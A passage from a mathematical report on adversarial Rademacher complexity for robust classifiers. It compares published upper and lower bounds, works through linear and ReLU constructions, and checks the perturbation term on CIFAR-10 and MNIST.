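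The repaired cover relies on the entrywise $l_1$ norm. The second version of the 2017 bound replaces that norm with the smaller $(2,1)$ norm, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the matrix's rows. The matrices with $(2,1)$ norm at most $a$ include all those with a single nonzero row of length at most $a$, which form a Euclidean ball in $d$ dimensions. Covering that ball to accuracy $a/2$ takes at least $2^d$ points, by comparison of volumes, so a cover that works for every input has a log-size of at least $d\ln2$. The standard proof avoids this dependence on $d$ by rescaling the coordinates to suit the fixed data, as *Bridging the Gap* explains, and this is why the paper keeps the $l_1$ norm. The volume argument rules out this method for the $(2,1)$ norm, but ARC could still be small.

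### The four bounds side by side

Replacing the norm also complicates the claim in *Bridging the Gap* that its bound is strictly tighter than that of Mustafa and colleagues. The paper argues that the $l_1$ norm exceeds the $(2,1)$ norm by a factor of at most $\sqrt d$, which is smaller than the other bound's extra factor of $\sqrt{ld}$. For a hidden layer, however, the factor depends on the length of the layer's rows, which is the width of the previous layer. Ignoring logarithms, the argument therefore holds only if no layer is wider than about $ld$. For ten layers on CIFAR-10 images, that allows widths up to about 30,000.

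The table leaves out three quantities that all four bounds contain: $\tilde B$, the product of layer norms, and the margin. The product uses Frobenius or spectral norms in the second row and spectral norms in the last two. The depth entries in the last two rows assume that the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is the same in every layer. The third row follows the account in *Bridging the Gap*, and the fourth refers to the repaired proof.

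| Bound | Norms of the weights | Width | Depth | Input dimension | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, first theorem | $l_1$ for output weights, Euclidean for each neuron | $\sqrt h$ | two layers only | $\sqrt d$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | Frobenius or spectral | $h$ | $\sqrt{l\log l}$ | inside $h$, since $h\ge d$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Mustafa and colleagues | spectral and $(2,1)$ | logarithmic, but also inside the $(2,1)$ norm | $l^2$ | $\sqrt d$ | $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ |
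| *Bridging the Gap* | spectral and entrywise $l_1$ | $\sqrt{\log h}$, but up to $h^{3/2}$ more through the ratio of the $l_1$ norm to the spectral norm | $l^{3/2}$ | $\sqrt{\log d}$, but also inside the $l_1$ norm | $\log n/\sqrt n$ |

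## Why the perturbation radius and input dimension cannot be removed

All four upper bounds contain the factor $\tilde B$, the largest Euclidean norm of a perturbed input, and apart from logarithms they depend on the radius $\epsilon$ only through this factor. An adversary who can change every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can move the input a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so under this attack $\tilde B$ can be as large as $B+\epsilon\sqrt d$. Lower bounds prove that ARC grows with $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The proof for linear classifiers is short, and the result extends to deep networks because some of them compute linear functions.

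### The penalty for a linear classifier

Take $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_r\le W$, where $\|w\|_r=(\sum_k|w_k|^r)^{1/r}$, and let $p=\infty$. The adversary lowers the margin most by moving each coordinate $x_k$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $yw_k$. Each coordinate then costs $\epsilon|w_k|$, so

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}y\,w\cdot x'=y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The first term depends on the data point. The penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ does not.

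Write $\mathcal F$ for the class of these classifiers, $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ for the class of their worst-case margins, and $q$ for the number with $1/r+1/q=1$. Yin and colleagues prove that for every sample

$$\max\Big\{\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F),\;c\,\frac{\epsilon Wd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\;\le\;\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\epsilon Wd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on nothing else. For Euclidean limits on the weights, $r=q=2$ and $d^{1/q}=\sqrt d$.

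To see why, fix the random signs. The signed sum for the classifier $w$ is

$$w\cdot u-v\|w\|_1,\qquad u=\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i,\quad v=\epsilon\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

Flipping all the signs turns $u$ into $-u$ and $v$ into $-v$, and the flipped signs are as likely as the original ones. Suppose $w$ gives the largest unperturbed sum, $w\cdot u$, for the original signs. If we use $w$ for the original signs and $-w$ for the flipped ones, the two signed sums are $w\cdot u-v\|w\|_1$ and $w\cdot u+v\|w\|_1$, which average to $w\cdot u$. So ARC is at least the standard complexity.

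For the other half of the lower bound, let $w_0$ be the vector whose entries all equal $Wd^{-1/r}$. Its $r$-norm is $W$ and its $l_1$ norm is $Wd^{1/q}$. When $v$ is negative, either $w_0$ or $-w_0$ has a non-negative product with $u$, so the supremum is at least $|v|Wd^{1/q}$. When $v$ is zero or positive, $w=0$ gives a sum of zero. Averaging over the signs gives

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge T,\qquad T=\frac{\epsilon Wd^{1/q}}{2n}\,\mathbb E\Big|\sum_i\sigma_i\Big|.$$

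Khintchine's inequality, a standard result on sums of random signs, implies that the expectation is at least $\sqrt{n/2}$. For large $n$ the expectation is about $0.8\sqrt n$, so $T$ is about $0.4\,\epsilon Wd^{1/q}/\sqrt n$.

For the upper bound, the penalty can raise the signed sum only when $v$ is negative, and then by at most $|v|Wd^{1/q}$, so ARC exceeds the standard complexity by at most $T$. ARC therefore lies between $\max\{\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F),T\}$ and $\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F)+T$, which differ by a factor of at most 2. In the two-point example with $\epsilon=0.5$, the standard complexity is 0.5, $T$ is 0.125, and ARC is their sum, 0.625.

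Yin and colleagues instead use a formula for the supremum, $W\|u-v\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)\|_q$. The formula is too large when $|u_k|<v$ for some coordinate $k$, because the best weight for that coordinate is zero but the formula still counts a contribution of $v-|u_k|$. In the two-point example, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.625 if $\mathrm{sgn}(0)$ is taken to be $\pm1$, as the next step of the proof requires. Their upper bound still holds because the formula never underestimates the supremum. Their proof of the lower bound relies on the formula being exact, but the sign-flipping argument above doesn't, so the theorem is correct.

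### A shift that all data points share

The penalty is the same at every data point, so the adversary in effect adds a constant between $-\epsilon Wd^{1/q}$ and 0 to the margins. $T$ is exactly the Rademacher complexity of the class of these constants. As in the two-point example, lowering all outputs together increases their correlation with the random signs whenever there are more minus signs than plus signs.

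Under the loss $\phi(t)=-t$, a linear classifier $w$ has robust loss $-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the same for every example, so it cancels when we subtract the training average from the expectation. Each linear classifier's robust generalization gap therefore equals its ordinary gap, whatever the radius and dimension, even though ARC grows in proportion to $\epsilon d^{1/q}$ once that term dominates.

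So the theorem proves that any valid bound on the ARC of the margin class must contain $\epsilon d^{1/q}$. Its consequences for the gap are much weaker. With a loss that bends, such as the ramp loss, the shift no longer cancels exactly, because it moves some margins from the slope to a flat part. A lower bound on the gap would have to measure that effect, and the linear theorem doesn't. (A result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need more samples in higher dimensions is a separate argument and does not go through ARC.)

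### Other attacks and other weight norms

Awasthi and colleagues extend the linear theorem to attacks in any norm. If the adversary may move the input by $\epsilon$ in the $p$-norm, the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$. The argument with flipped signs still works, and in place of $d^{1/q}$ it gives the largest value that $\|w\|_{p^*}$ can take when $\|w\|_r\le1$. That value is

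$$\max\{1,\;d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\}.$$

| Limit on the weights | Attack with $p=1$ | Attack with $p=2$ | Attack with $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ norm ($r=1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm ($r=2$) | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| Largest entry ($r=\infty$) | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

The factor is 1 whenever $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Because it depends on both norms, a claim that robustness adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ is incomplete unless it specifies the attack and the limit on the weights. With an $l_1$ limit on the weights, the penalty does not depend on the dimension for any $p$. The standard complexity may still depend on it weakly, since the upper bound from Awasthi and colleagues for $r=1$ contains $\sqrt{\log(2d)}$.

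Xiao and colleagues quote the general lower bound with a constant of $1/2$ in front of $\epsilon W/\sqrt n$ and the dimension factor. This constant is slightly too large, because if all inputs lie at the origin, the ARC equals $T$, whose constant is about 0.4 for large $n$. Correcting the constant does not change the order of the bound.

### One path through a network

A network class inherits the linear lower bound if it contains enough linear functions. Suppose the activation is the identity, and choose the weights as follows.

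1. The first row of $W_1$ is a vector $w$ with $\|w\|_2\le M_1$, and its other rows are zero.
2. Each later matrix $W_j$ has the single nonzero entry $M_j$, in its top left corner.
3. The signal then passes through only the first neuron of each layer, and the network computes $M_l\cdots M_2\,w\cdot x$.

As $w$ varies, these networks produce every linear function whose weight vector has Euclidean norm at most $\prod_jM_j$. All the matrices have rank one, so their spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and the networks belong to the class whichever norm defines it.

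A subclass has no greater complexity than the full class. This also holds for adversarial complexity because the adversary attacks each function separately, so the worst-case margins of the linear functions are among those of the full class. The ARC of the network class is therefore at least that of the linear class with $W=\prod_jM_j$, and at least about $0.4\,\epsilon\sqrt d\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$ for the attack with $p=\infty$.

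The reduction uses only one neuron in each hidden layer, so the resulting bound has no factor for width and depends on depth only through the product of norms. The bound is also weaker for the entrywise $l_1$ norm. In that case the first row must satisfy $\|w\|_1\le M_1$, so the linear functions have $r=1$ and the dimension factor is 1.

### Two paths for ReLU

With ReLU activations, a single path computes a multiple of $\max\{w\cdot x,0\}$, which is not linear. Yin and colleagues nevertheless prove a lower bound for ReLU networks that holds on every sample. Their class limits only the product of the spectral norms, here written $M$, and the attack has $p=\infty$:

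$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge c\,M\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big).$$

The proof uses the fact, from the 2017 paper by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, that this class contains every linear function with Euclidean norm at most $M/2$. The rest follows from the linear theorem with $r=2$, where the standard complexity gives the term with $\|X\|_F$ and the penalty gives the term with $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

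A construction with two paths shows where the $2$ in $M/2$ comes from. Any number $t$ equals $\max\{t,0\}-\max\{-t,0\}$. The first matrix has rows $w$ and $-w$, so after the ReLU one neuron holds the positive part of $w\cdot x$ and the other holds the negative part. The middle matrices pass both values on, and the ReLUs leave them unchanged because neither is negative. The last matrix subtracts the second value from the first. The spectral norms are $\sqrt2\|w\|_2$ for the first matrix, 1 for each middle matrix and $\sqrt2$ for the last, so their product is $2\|w\|_2$ at any depth of two layers or more.

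The lower bound is weaker with Frobenius norms, because each middle matrix has two entries equal to 1 and so has Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms becomes $2^{l/2}\|w\|_2$, so the construction only guarantees linear functions of norm at most $\prod_jM_j/2^{l/2}$. At ten layers, this divides the lower bound by 32.

Yin and colleagues contrast their lower bound with the 2017 upper bound for unperturbed inputs, which depends only logarithmically on the dimension once the norms are fixed. The two bounds concern different classes, because the upper bound also limits the $(2,1)$ norm of each matrix. But the matrices in the two-path construction have $(2,1)$ norms of at most twice their spectral norms, so the lower bound also holds for classes that limit both norms, with a product of spectral limits in place of $M$. This requires each $(2,1)$ limit to be at least twice the spectral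 limit. For such classes, it is fair to contrast a logarithm of the dimension with $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

If all inputs have Euclidean norm $B$, then $\|X\|_F=B\sqrt n$ and the lower bound becomes $cM(B+\epsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$. The factor $B+\epsilon\sqrt d$ matches the largest value that $\tilde B$ can take. The factor $\tilde B$ in the upper bounds, including its $\sqrt d$ term for this attack, is therefore necessary for spectral classes.

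The upper bounds contain other factors of $\sqrt d$ that the lower bound does not show to be necessary. Awasthi and colleagues' first theorem has one from counting weights, and the bound by Mustafa and colleagues has one from counting perturbations. Both factors multiply $\tilde B$, and both remain for a Euclidean attack ($p=2$), where the lower bound has no dimension factor. For CIFAR-10 images, each factor is about 55.

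### A chosen dataset

Xiao and colleagues use the single path, with the identity activation, for their own lower bound for Frobenius limits. Their dataset amounts to $n$ copies of one input. The theorem in the main text contains no dimension factor, but the proof in the appendix reaches a stronger bound,

$$\frac{\max\{1,\,d^{1/2-1/p}\}\,(B+\epsilon)\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n},$$

up to a constant.

For $p\le2$ the two statements agree, because the dimension factor is 1. For $p=\infty$, the attack used in the paper's experiments, the theorem as stated leaves out $\sqrt d$. The paper's full upper bound also contains the factor $\max\{1,d^{1/2-1/p}\}$, so it matches the appendix version of the lower bound on this factor for every attack. The authors also prove both bounds when the largest row sum of absolute values is limited. This case corresponds to $r=1$, so the factor is 1 for every $p$.

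In these formulas $B$ measures inputs in the attack's own norm, which affects the choice of dataset. The proof gives the input equal entries, which makes its Euclidean norm as large as possible when $p\ge2$. When $p<2$, equal entries make the Euclidean norm smaller than $B$ by a power of $d$, so the input should instead have a single nonzero entry. Under row-sum limits, the input should have a single nonzero entry at every finite $p$. The paper's lemma on norms lists both cases, so the correction follows directly from it.

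A lower bound that grows with $\epsilon$ and $\sqrt d$ also holds with ReLU in place of the identity activation. Let every input have all entries equal to $B$, let every label be $+1$, and let $p=\infty$. Consider a one-path ReLU network whose first row has all entries equal to $M_1/\sqrt d$ and whose last nonzero weight is $-M_l$. The adversary raises every entry to $B+\epsilon$, so the worst-case margin at every point is $-\sqrt d\,(B+\epsilon)\prod_jM_j$. Choosing this network when negative Rademacher signs outnumber positive ones, and the zero network otherwise, gives ARC of at least about $0.4\sqrt d\,(B+\epsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. The bound does not lose a factor of $2^{l/2}$, because one path is enough when the adversary cannot push the signal below zero.

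Such a dataset is a valid worst case for ARC, but it is a strange learning problem. If the distribution always produces the same input and label, new data is identical to the training data, so every network has a generalization gap of zero.

### The term on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The amount $\epsilon\sqrt d$ adds in practice depends on the inputs. The table uses pixel values between 0 and 1 and the usual radii for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of $28\times28$-pixel images of handwritten digits.

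| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension $d$ | 3,072 | 784 |
| Radius $\epsilon$ | $8/255\approx0.031$ | 0.3 |
| $\epsilon\sqrt d$ | 1.74 | 8.4 |
| Typical Euclidean norm of an image | about 28 | about 9.4 |
| Ratio of the two | about 6% | about 89% |

Replacing $B$ with $B+\epsilon\sqrt d$ raises the bound by about 6 percent on CIFAR-10 and nearly doubles it on MNIST. The increase is larger on MNIST, despite its smaller dimension, because the perturbation radius is almost ten times as large and the images are mostly black, which makes $B$ small.

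Dividing both quantities by $\sqrt d$ makes this plain:

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt d}{\|x\|_2}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_kx_k^2}}.$$

The denominator on the right is the root mean square pixel value, roughly 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for MNIST. If images gain resolution while their brightness stays the same, $\|x\|_2$ and $\epsilon\sqrt d$ both grow like $\sqrt d$, so their ratio does not change with dimension.

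Suppose, for instance, that each pixel becomes a $2\times2$ patch of the same brightness. The dimension quadruples and $\epsilon\sqrt d$ doubles. A linear classifier can divide each old weight equally among the four new pixels. This leaves its outputs and $l_1$ norm unchanged, so the adversary can do as much damage as before. The Euclidean norm of the weights halves, which offsets the doubling of $B+\epsilon\sqrt d$.

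The term does add an order of magnitude when input norms stay bounded as the dimension grows. Inputs with $k$ entries equal to 1 and the rest 0 have norm $\sqrt k$, so the ratio is $\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}$, which increases with $d$ if $k$ is fixed. Yin and colleagues accordingly conclude that ARC could be an order of magnitude larger than the standard complexity, depending on the data distribution.

Xiao and colleagues measure inputs in the attack's norm, which hides this comparison. For $p=\infty$, an image with at least one fully bright pixel has $B=1$, and the factor in their upper bound is $\sqrt d\,(1+\epsilon)$. This factor is about 57 for CIFAR-10 and 36 for MNIST, whereas $\|x\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d$ is typically about 30 and 18. Stating the bound in the attack's norm therefore loosens it by a factor of about 2 on ordinary images, and by more on darker ones.

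### Experiments with resized digits

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on MNIST with linear classifiers for ten classes. The worst input is computable here too, because the adversary lowers the score difference between classes $y$ and $y'$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w_y-w_{y'}\|_1$. They trained on these exact worst-case inputs rather than the output of an approximate attack. For each training run they drew only 1,000 images at random, to make the gap easier to see.

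The experiment used three versions of the images, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. Shrinking an image replaced each $2\times2$ patch with one pixel whose value was the square root of the patch's sum of squares. Enlarging an image replaced each pixel with a $2\times2$ patch at half the brightness. Both operations preserve the Euclidean norm of every image. For radii $\epsilon$ up to 0.015, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy grew with the number of pixels. At the largest radius, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is 0.21, 0.42 and 0.84 for the three sizes, or about 2, 4 and 9 percent of a typical image norm.

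The trend agrees with the theory, but because the brightness is halved, a linear classifier needs weights with twice the $l_1$ norm to give the same outputs on the enlarged images, which doubles the penalty. An attack of radius $\epsilon$ on the enlarged images is therefore equivalent to an attack of radius $2\epsilon$ on the originals. If training starts with all weights at zero, gradient descent keeps the four weights in each patch equal and learns exactly the classifier it would have learned from the original images at radius $2\epsilon$. The comparison between 784 and 3,136 pixels thus confirms that the gap grows with the radius, but it provides no evidence that higher dimension does harm when pixel brightness stays the same.

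### Experiments with an $l_1$ penalty

The other prediction they tested is that small $l_1$ norms help, since the dimension factor is 1 when $r=1$. They also have a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks that points the same way. It replaces the robust loss with a larger surrogate, which a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem with efficient solvers, can compute. With a limit $b_1$ on the entrywise $l_1$ norm of the first matrix and a limit $b_2$ on the $(2,1)$ norm of the transposed second one (as the paper defines that norm), the radius contributes

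$$\frac{2\epsilon b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

to the bound on the robust test error. No factor of $d$ is visible, but a first layer with many weights of similar size has a large $l_1$ norm, so the dimension can return through $b_1$.

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues added $\lambda\|W\|_1$ to the training loss, where $\|W\|_1$ is the entrywise $l_1$ norm, and compared $\lambda=0$, $0.001$ and $0.002$ at radii up to 0.03. They trained ten times per combination, each time on a new random set of 1,000 images. The robust gap fell as $\lambda$ rose. They then trained a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the whole MNIST training set, using PGD both for training and for measuring the robust errors, with $\lambda$ up to 0.008. The gap again fell as $\lambda$ rose.

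These results are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. Almost any penalty on the weights restricts what a network can fit, and the experiments include no Euclidean penalty of comparable strength, so they don't show whether the $l_1$ norm in particular matters. They also measure the difference between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new images, which can shrink because the classifier does better on new images or because it does worse on the training images.

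## When adversarial complexity exceeds standard complexity and when it does not

For norm-bounded linear classifiers, the ARC of the margins is never below the standard complexity and exceeds it by at most the shift term $T$, which is about $0.4\,\epsilon W\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ for Euclidean limits and the attack with $p=\infty$. Under the same limits, the standard complexity is between $0.7$ and $1$ times $W\bar B/\sqrt n$, where $\bar B$ is the root mean square norm of the inputs. ARC can therefore reach ten times the standard complexity only if $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is at least about $16\bar B$, and it always does if $\epsilon\sqrt d$ exceeds $25\bar B$.

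The ratios for images are far smaller. On CIFAR-10, where $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is about 6 percent of a typical image's norm, the ARC of the linear class exceeds the standard complexity by at most about 3.5 percent. On MNIST the excess is at most about 50 percent. For sparse inputs that each represent one word by a single 1 among zeros, a vocabulary of about 63,000 words makes ARC ten times the standard complexity at $\epsilon=0.1$.

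With an $l_1$ limit on the weights, $T$ no longer depends on the dimension. ARC is then at most about 1.6 times the standard complexity if at least one coordinate has a root mean square value of $\epsilon$ or more over the sample. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the norm used to regularize a linear classifier should suit the attack.

### Where the linear ordering comes from

The proof for linear classes pairs $w$ under one set of random signs with $-w$ under the opposite signs. The same pairing works for any class that contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. Let $a_i$ be the amount by which the adversary can lower $y_if$ in the ball around $x_i$, and $b_i$ the amount by which $y_if$ can rise there. The two signed sums then average to

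$$\sum_i\sigma_iy_if(x_i)+\frac12\sum_i\sigma_i(b_i-a_i).$$

For a linear classifier, $a_i=b_i$, so the second sum vanishes and ARC is at least the standard complexity. The same holds for any such class whose functions rise and fall equally far in every ball. A ReLU network meets this condition when it has no kink inside any ball, because it is then affine on each one. ARC can be smaller than the standard complexity only if some functions in the class are not affine within the perturbation radius, or if the class lacks the negatives of its members.

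The adversarial complexity of a loss class can also be lower than its standard complexity, even for linear predictors. In the two-point example at radius 2, the ARC of the loss class is 0, whereas the standard complexity of the ramp losses with $\gamma=1$ is 0.375.

### A single ReLU unit

The simplest function that bends is one ReLU unit. Awasthi and colleagues study the margins $y\,\rho(w\cdot x)$ with $\|w\|_r\le W$. (Their displayed definition puts the label inside the ReLU, but their discussion uses this form.) The adversary turns the margin into

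$$y\,\rho\big(w\cdot x-\epsilon y\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

Write $\kappa=\max\{1,d^{1-1/r-1/p}\}$ for the dimension factor of the linear theorem, $\mathcal F$ for the linear class, and $\tilde{\mathcal G}$ for the class of these worst-case margins. The upper bound is

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal G})\le\mathcal R_{I_\epsilon}(\mathcal F)+\frac{\epsilon W\kappa}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Here $I_\epsilon$ contains all points with label $-1$ and the points with label $+1$ that satisfy $\|x_i\|_p>\epsilon$. The first term is the standard complexity of the linear class, with the sum restricted to $I_\epsilon$ but still divided by $n$. The adversary can move the remaining points to the origin, where the unit outputs 0 for any weights, so they contribute nothing to ARC. For the points in $I_\epsilon$, the contraction inequality removes the ReLU and leaves the linear problem.

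The lower bound also depends on the data:

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal G})\ge\frac{W}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sup_{\|s\|_r=1}\Big(\sum_i\rho\big(s\cdot x_i-\epsilon y_i\|s\|_{p^*}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof of the lower bound needs only two members of the class, $w=Ws$ and $w=0$. Choosing the one with the larger signed sum for each set of signs gives, on average, half the expected absolute value of the sum for $w=Ws$, which Khintchine's inequality bounds from below. Only points where the unit is still active after the attack contribute to this sum.

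Awasthi and colleagues show that this bound contains the dimension factor if the unit stays active by a clear margin at enough points. Let $s^*$ be a direction of unit $r$-norm with $\|s^*\|_{p^*}=\kappa$. If the attacked input to the unit exceeds $\delta\epsilon\kappa$ at $m$ of the points, ARC is at least $\delta\epsilon W\kappa\sqrt m/(2\sqrt2\,n)$. (The paper has $m$ where the derivation gives $\sqrt m$.) They leave open how close their two bounds are.

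The lower bound for the dimension term comes from the points with label $-1$. At each of these points, the adversary raises the input to the unit by $\epsilon\kappa$. Either $s^*$ or $-s^*$ has a non-negative product with at least half of them, so the condition holds there with $\delta=1$. If there are $n_-$ such points, ARC is at least $\epsilon W\kappa\sqrt{n_-}/(4n)$. When half the labels are negative, this is within a factor of 3 of the dimension term in the upper bound.

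The upper and lower bounds differ more in their terms without $\epsilon$. For $n$ orthogonal inputs of norm $B$, with Euclidean weight limits and $\epsilon=0$, the upper bound is $WB/\sqrt n$, while the lower bound is of order $WB/n$ because no single direction $s$ suits all the inputs. The upper bound has the right order, since $w\cdot x=\rho(w\cdot x)-\rho(-w\cdot x)$ implies that the linear class has at most twice the standard complexity of the single unit.

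To compare ARC with standard complexity, suppose every input in the sample is the same vector of norm $B>\epsilon$, and both the attack and the weight limit are Euclidean.

| Label of every point | Largest size of the margin, unperturbed | Largest size after the adversary | ARC divided by standard complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $WB$ | $W(B-\epsilon)$ | $1-\epsilon/B$ |
| $-1$ | $WB$ | $W(B+\epsilon)$ | $1+\epsilon/B$ |

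At any radius below $B$, ARC can be smaller or larger than the standard complexity for the same norm-bounded class and inputs, depending only on the labels. The linear argument does not apply because a single unit never outputs a negative number, so the class is not closed under negation.

### Dips beside the training points

The differences above are modest, but two examples invented for this report show how large they can become when functions are allowed to bend sharply.

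Let the inputs be numbers, let all labels be $+1$, and let the $n$ training points lie at least $3\epsilon$ apart. For every subset $A$ of the points, define

$$f_A(x)=-\frac1\epsilon\sum_{i\in A}\Big[\rho(x-x_i)-2\rho(x-x_i-\epsilon)+\rho(x-x_i-2\epsilon)\Big].$$

Three ReLU units make each dip. The function is 0 at $x_i$, falls to $-1$ at $x_i+\epsilon$, and returns to 0 at $x_i+2\epsilon$, before the next ball begins. Its slope has magnitude $1/\epsilon$ on both sides of the dip. Any function that makes this dip must be at least this steep somewhere, because it has to fall by 1 within a distance of $\epsilon$.

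Every $f_A$ vanishes at every training point, so the standard complexity is 0. The worst-case margin is $-1$ for the points in $A$ and 0 for the others. For any draw of the random signs, the signed sum is largest when $A$ is the set of points with a minus sign. The sum then equals the number of minus signs, which averages $n/2$, so dividing by $n$ gives an ARC of $1/2$.

Adding 1 to all the functions gives the same result for ramp losses with $\gamma=1$. Every ordinary loss on the sample is 0, while the robust losses are 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, so the ARC of the loss class reaches its maximum. The generalization gap can be just as large. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from a grid of $N$ points, with $N$ much larger than the sample size $n$, and the class has a function for every subset of the grid. The function that dips beside every grid point missing from the sample has robust training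 loss 0 and robust test loss at least $1-n/N$, although its ordinary loss is 0 everywhere. The extra complexity here corresponds to real overfitting, unlike in the linear case, where ARC could grow without affecting the gap.

### Waves inside every ball

For the opposite case, let $\tau$ be a triangle wave between $-1$ and $1$ with period 1, and consider the functions $\tau(\omega x)$ for all $\omega\ge1/(2\epsilon)$. Their period is at most $2\epsilon$, so every perturbation ball contains a peak and a trough. Their slope is at least $2/\epsilon$ in absolute value.

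The adversary can always push the output to $-1$ if the label is $+1$, and to $+1$ if the label is $-1$, so every function has worst-case margin $-1$ at every point. The class of worst-case margins therefore contains only the constant $-1$, and its ARC is 0.

The standard complexity can be as large as 1, the maximum for functions with values between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose no integer combination of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ equals 0 except the one whose coefficients are all 0. Kronecker's theorem then gives arbitrarily large $\omega$ for which $\omega x_1,\dots,\omega x_n$ are all as close as we like to any chosen positions within the period. So for every pattern of random signs, some wave in the class is close to the matching sign, $+1$ or $-1$, at each training point.

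Deep ReLU networks can produce such waves with few units, because a layer of two units can fold an interval onto itself, and each additional fold doubles both the number of teeth and the slope. The low ARC does not help a learner, however, because every function in the class fails at every input under attack.

### How norm limits restrict the examples

The slope of a ReLU network is at most the product $M$ of its spectral norms. For scalar inputs, the dips therefore need $M\ge1/\epsilon$ and the waves need $M\ge2/\epsilon$. For images under an attack with $p=\infty$, the adversary can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so functions that vary with overall brightness can be less steep. On CIFAR-10 the minimum slopes drop to about 0.6 for the dips and 1.15 for the waves. A limit on $M$ excludes these examples for being too steep only if it is very strict.

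Making many dips also requires a larger product of norms than the slope alone does. Each dip changes the slope of the function by a total of $4/\epsilon$, so a network with one hidden layer needs a product of norms, spectral or Frobenius, of at least $4n/\epsilon$ to make all $n$ dips. If $M$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the dips have to become shallower. Their depth is at most $M\epsilon/(4n)$ when all $n$ occur together, and the resulting ARC is of order $1/n$, well below the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

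Both examples are also hand-picked families. A class that consists of all networks within given norm limits contains many linear functions, and these keep its ARC from collapsing. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and a limit $M$ on the product of the Frobenius norms, this gives a bound that holds on every sample and for every attack. Let

$$E=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_2.$$

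1. By the two-path construction, the class contains every linear function of Euclidean norm at most $M/2$, so the linear ordering puts its ARC at $ME/2$ or more.
2. Without an adversary, a network correlates best with the signs by placing all its weight on one neuron. The sign of the outgoing weight costs a factor of at most 2, and contraction removes the ReLU, so the standard complexity is at most $2ME$.

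The ARC of the full class is therefore never less than a quarter of its standard complexity. The argument does not show whether ARC can fall below the standard complexity. For deeper networks, both steps lose another constant factor at each layer, so the bound is too weak to be useful by ten layers.

A recent result limits the difference in both directions without determining its sign. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, starts from the amount by which the loss of $f$ can rise inside the ball around each training point. The difference between ARC and standard complexity is at most the Rademacher complexity of these rises, and hence at most the largest average rise of any function in the class. If the activation and the loss have slope at most 1, the average rise in a network is at most

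$$\epsilon\prod_j\|W_j\|,$$

with matrix norms that match the norm of the attack. This bound has no factor for width, depth or the size of the inputs, but it does not shrink as $n$ grows. Chu accepts this as the price of removing the other factors.

For the usual attack on CIFAR-10, Chu's bound on the difference between adversarial and standard complexity is $1.74M/\gamma$ in spectral norms with a ramp loss. Two complexities of losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most $1/2$, so the bound is informative only if $M/\gamma$ is below about 0.29. The bound does not shrink as the sample size $n$ grows, and no bound that uses only the slope can. Dips of slope $L$ and depth $\epsilon L$ have standard complexity 0 and ARC $\epsilon L/2$ for every $n$, so such a bound can improve on Chu's by a factor of 2 at most. Recovering the factor $1/\sqrt n$ requires more information about the class. For linear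 classifiers, it is enough that the rise is the same at every point.

### Counting error patterns

Combinatorial results also show no general ordering between adversarial and standard complexity. They concern classifiers that output only $+1$ or $-1$, so they do not depend on slopes or margins. A class shatters a set of points if, for every labeling of the points, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. For example, halfspaces in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$. A class of VC dimension $v$ has Rademacher complexity of at most order $\sqrt{v/n}$ on every sample of $n$ points.

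Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define an adversarial version. A classifier makes a robust error at a labeled example if some permitted perturbation makes it wrong. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labeled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust errors. If it equals $v$, then choosing the classifier with the fewest robust training errors comes within $\eta$ of the best robust error in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of samples of order

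$$\frac{v\log(v/\eta)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}.$$

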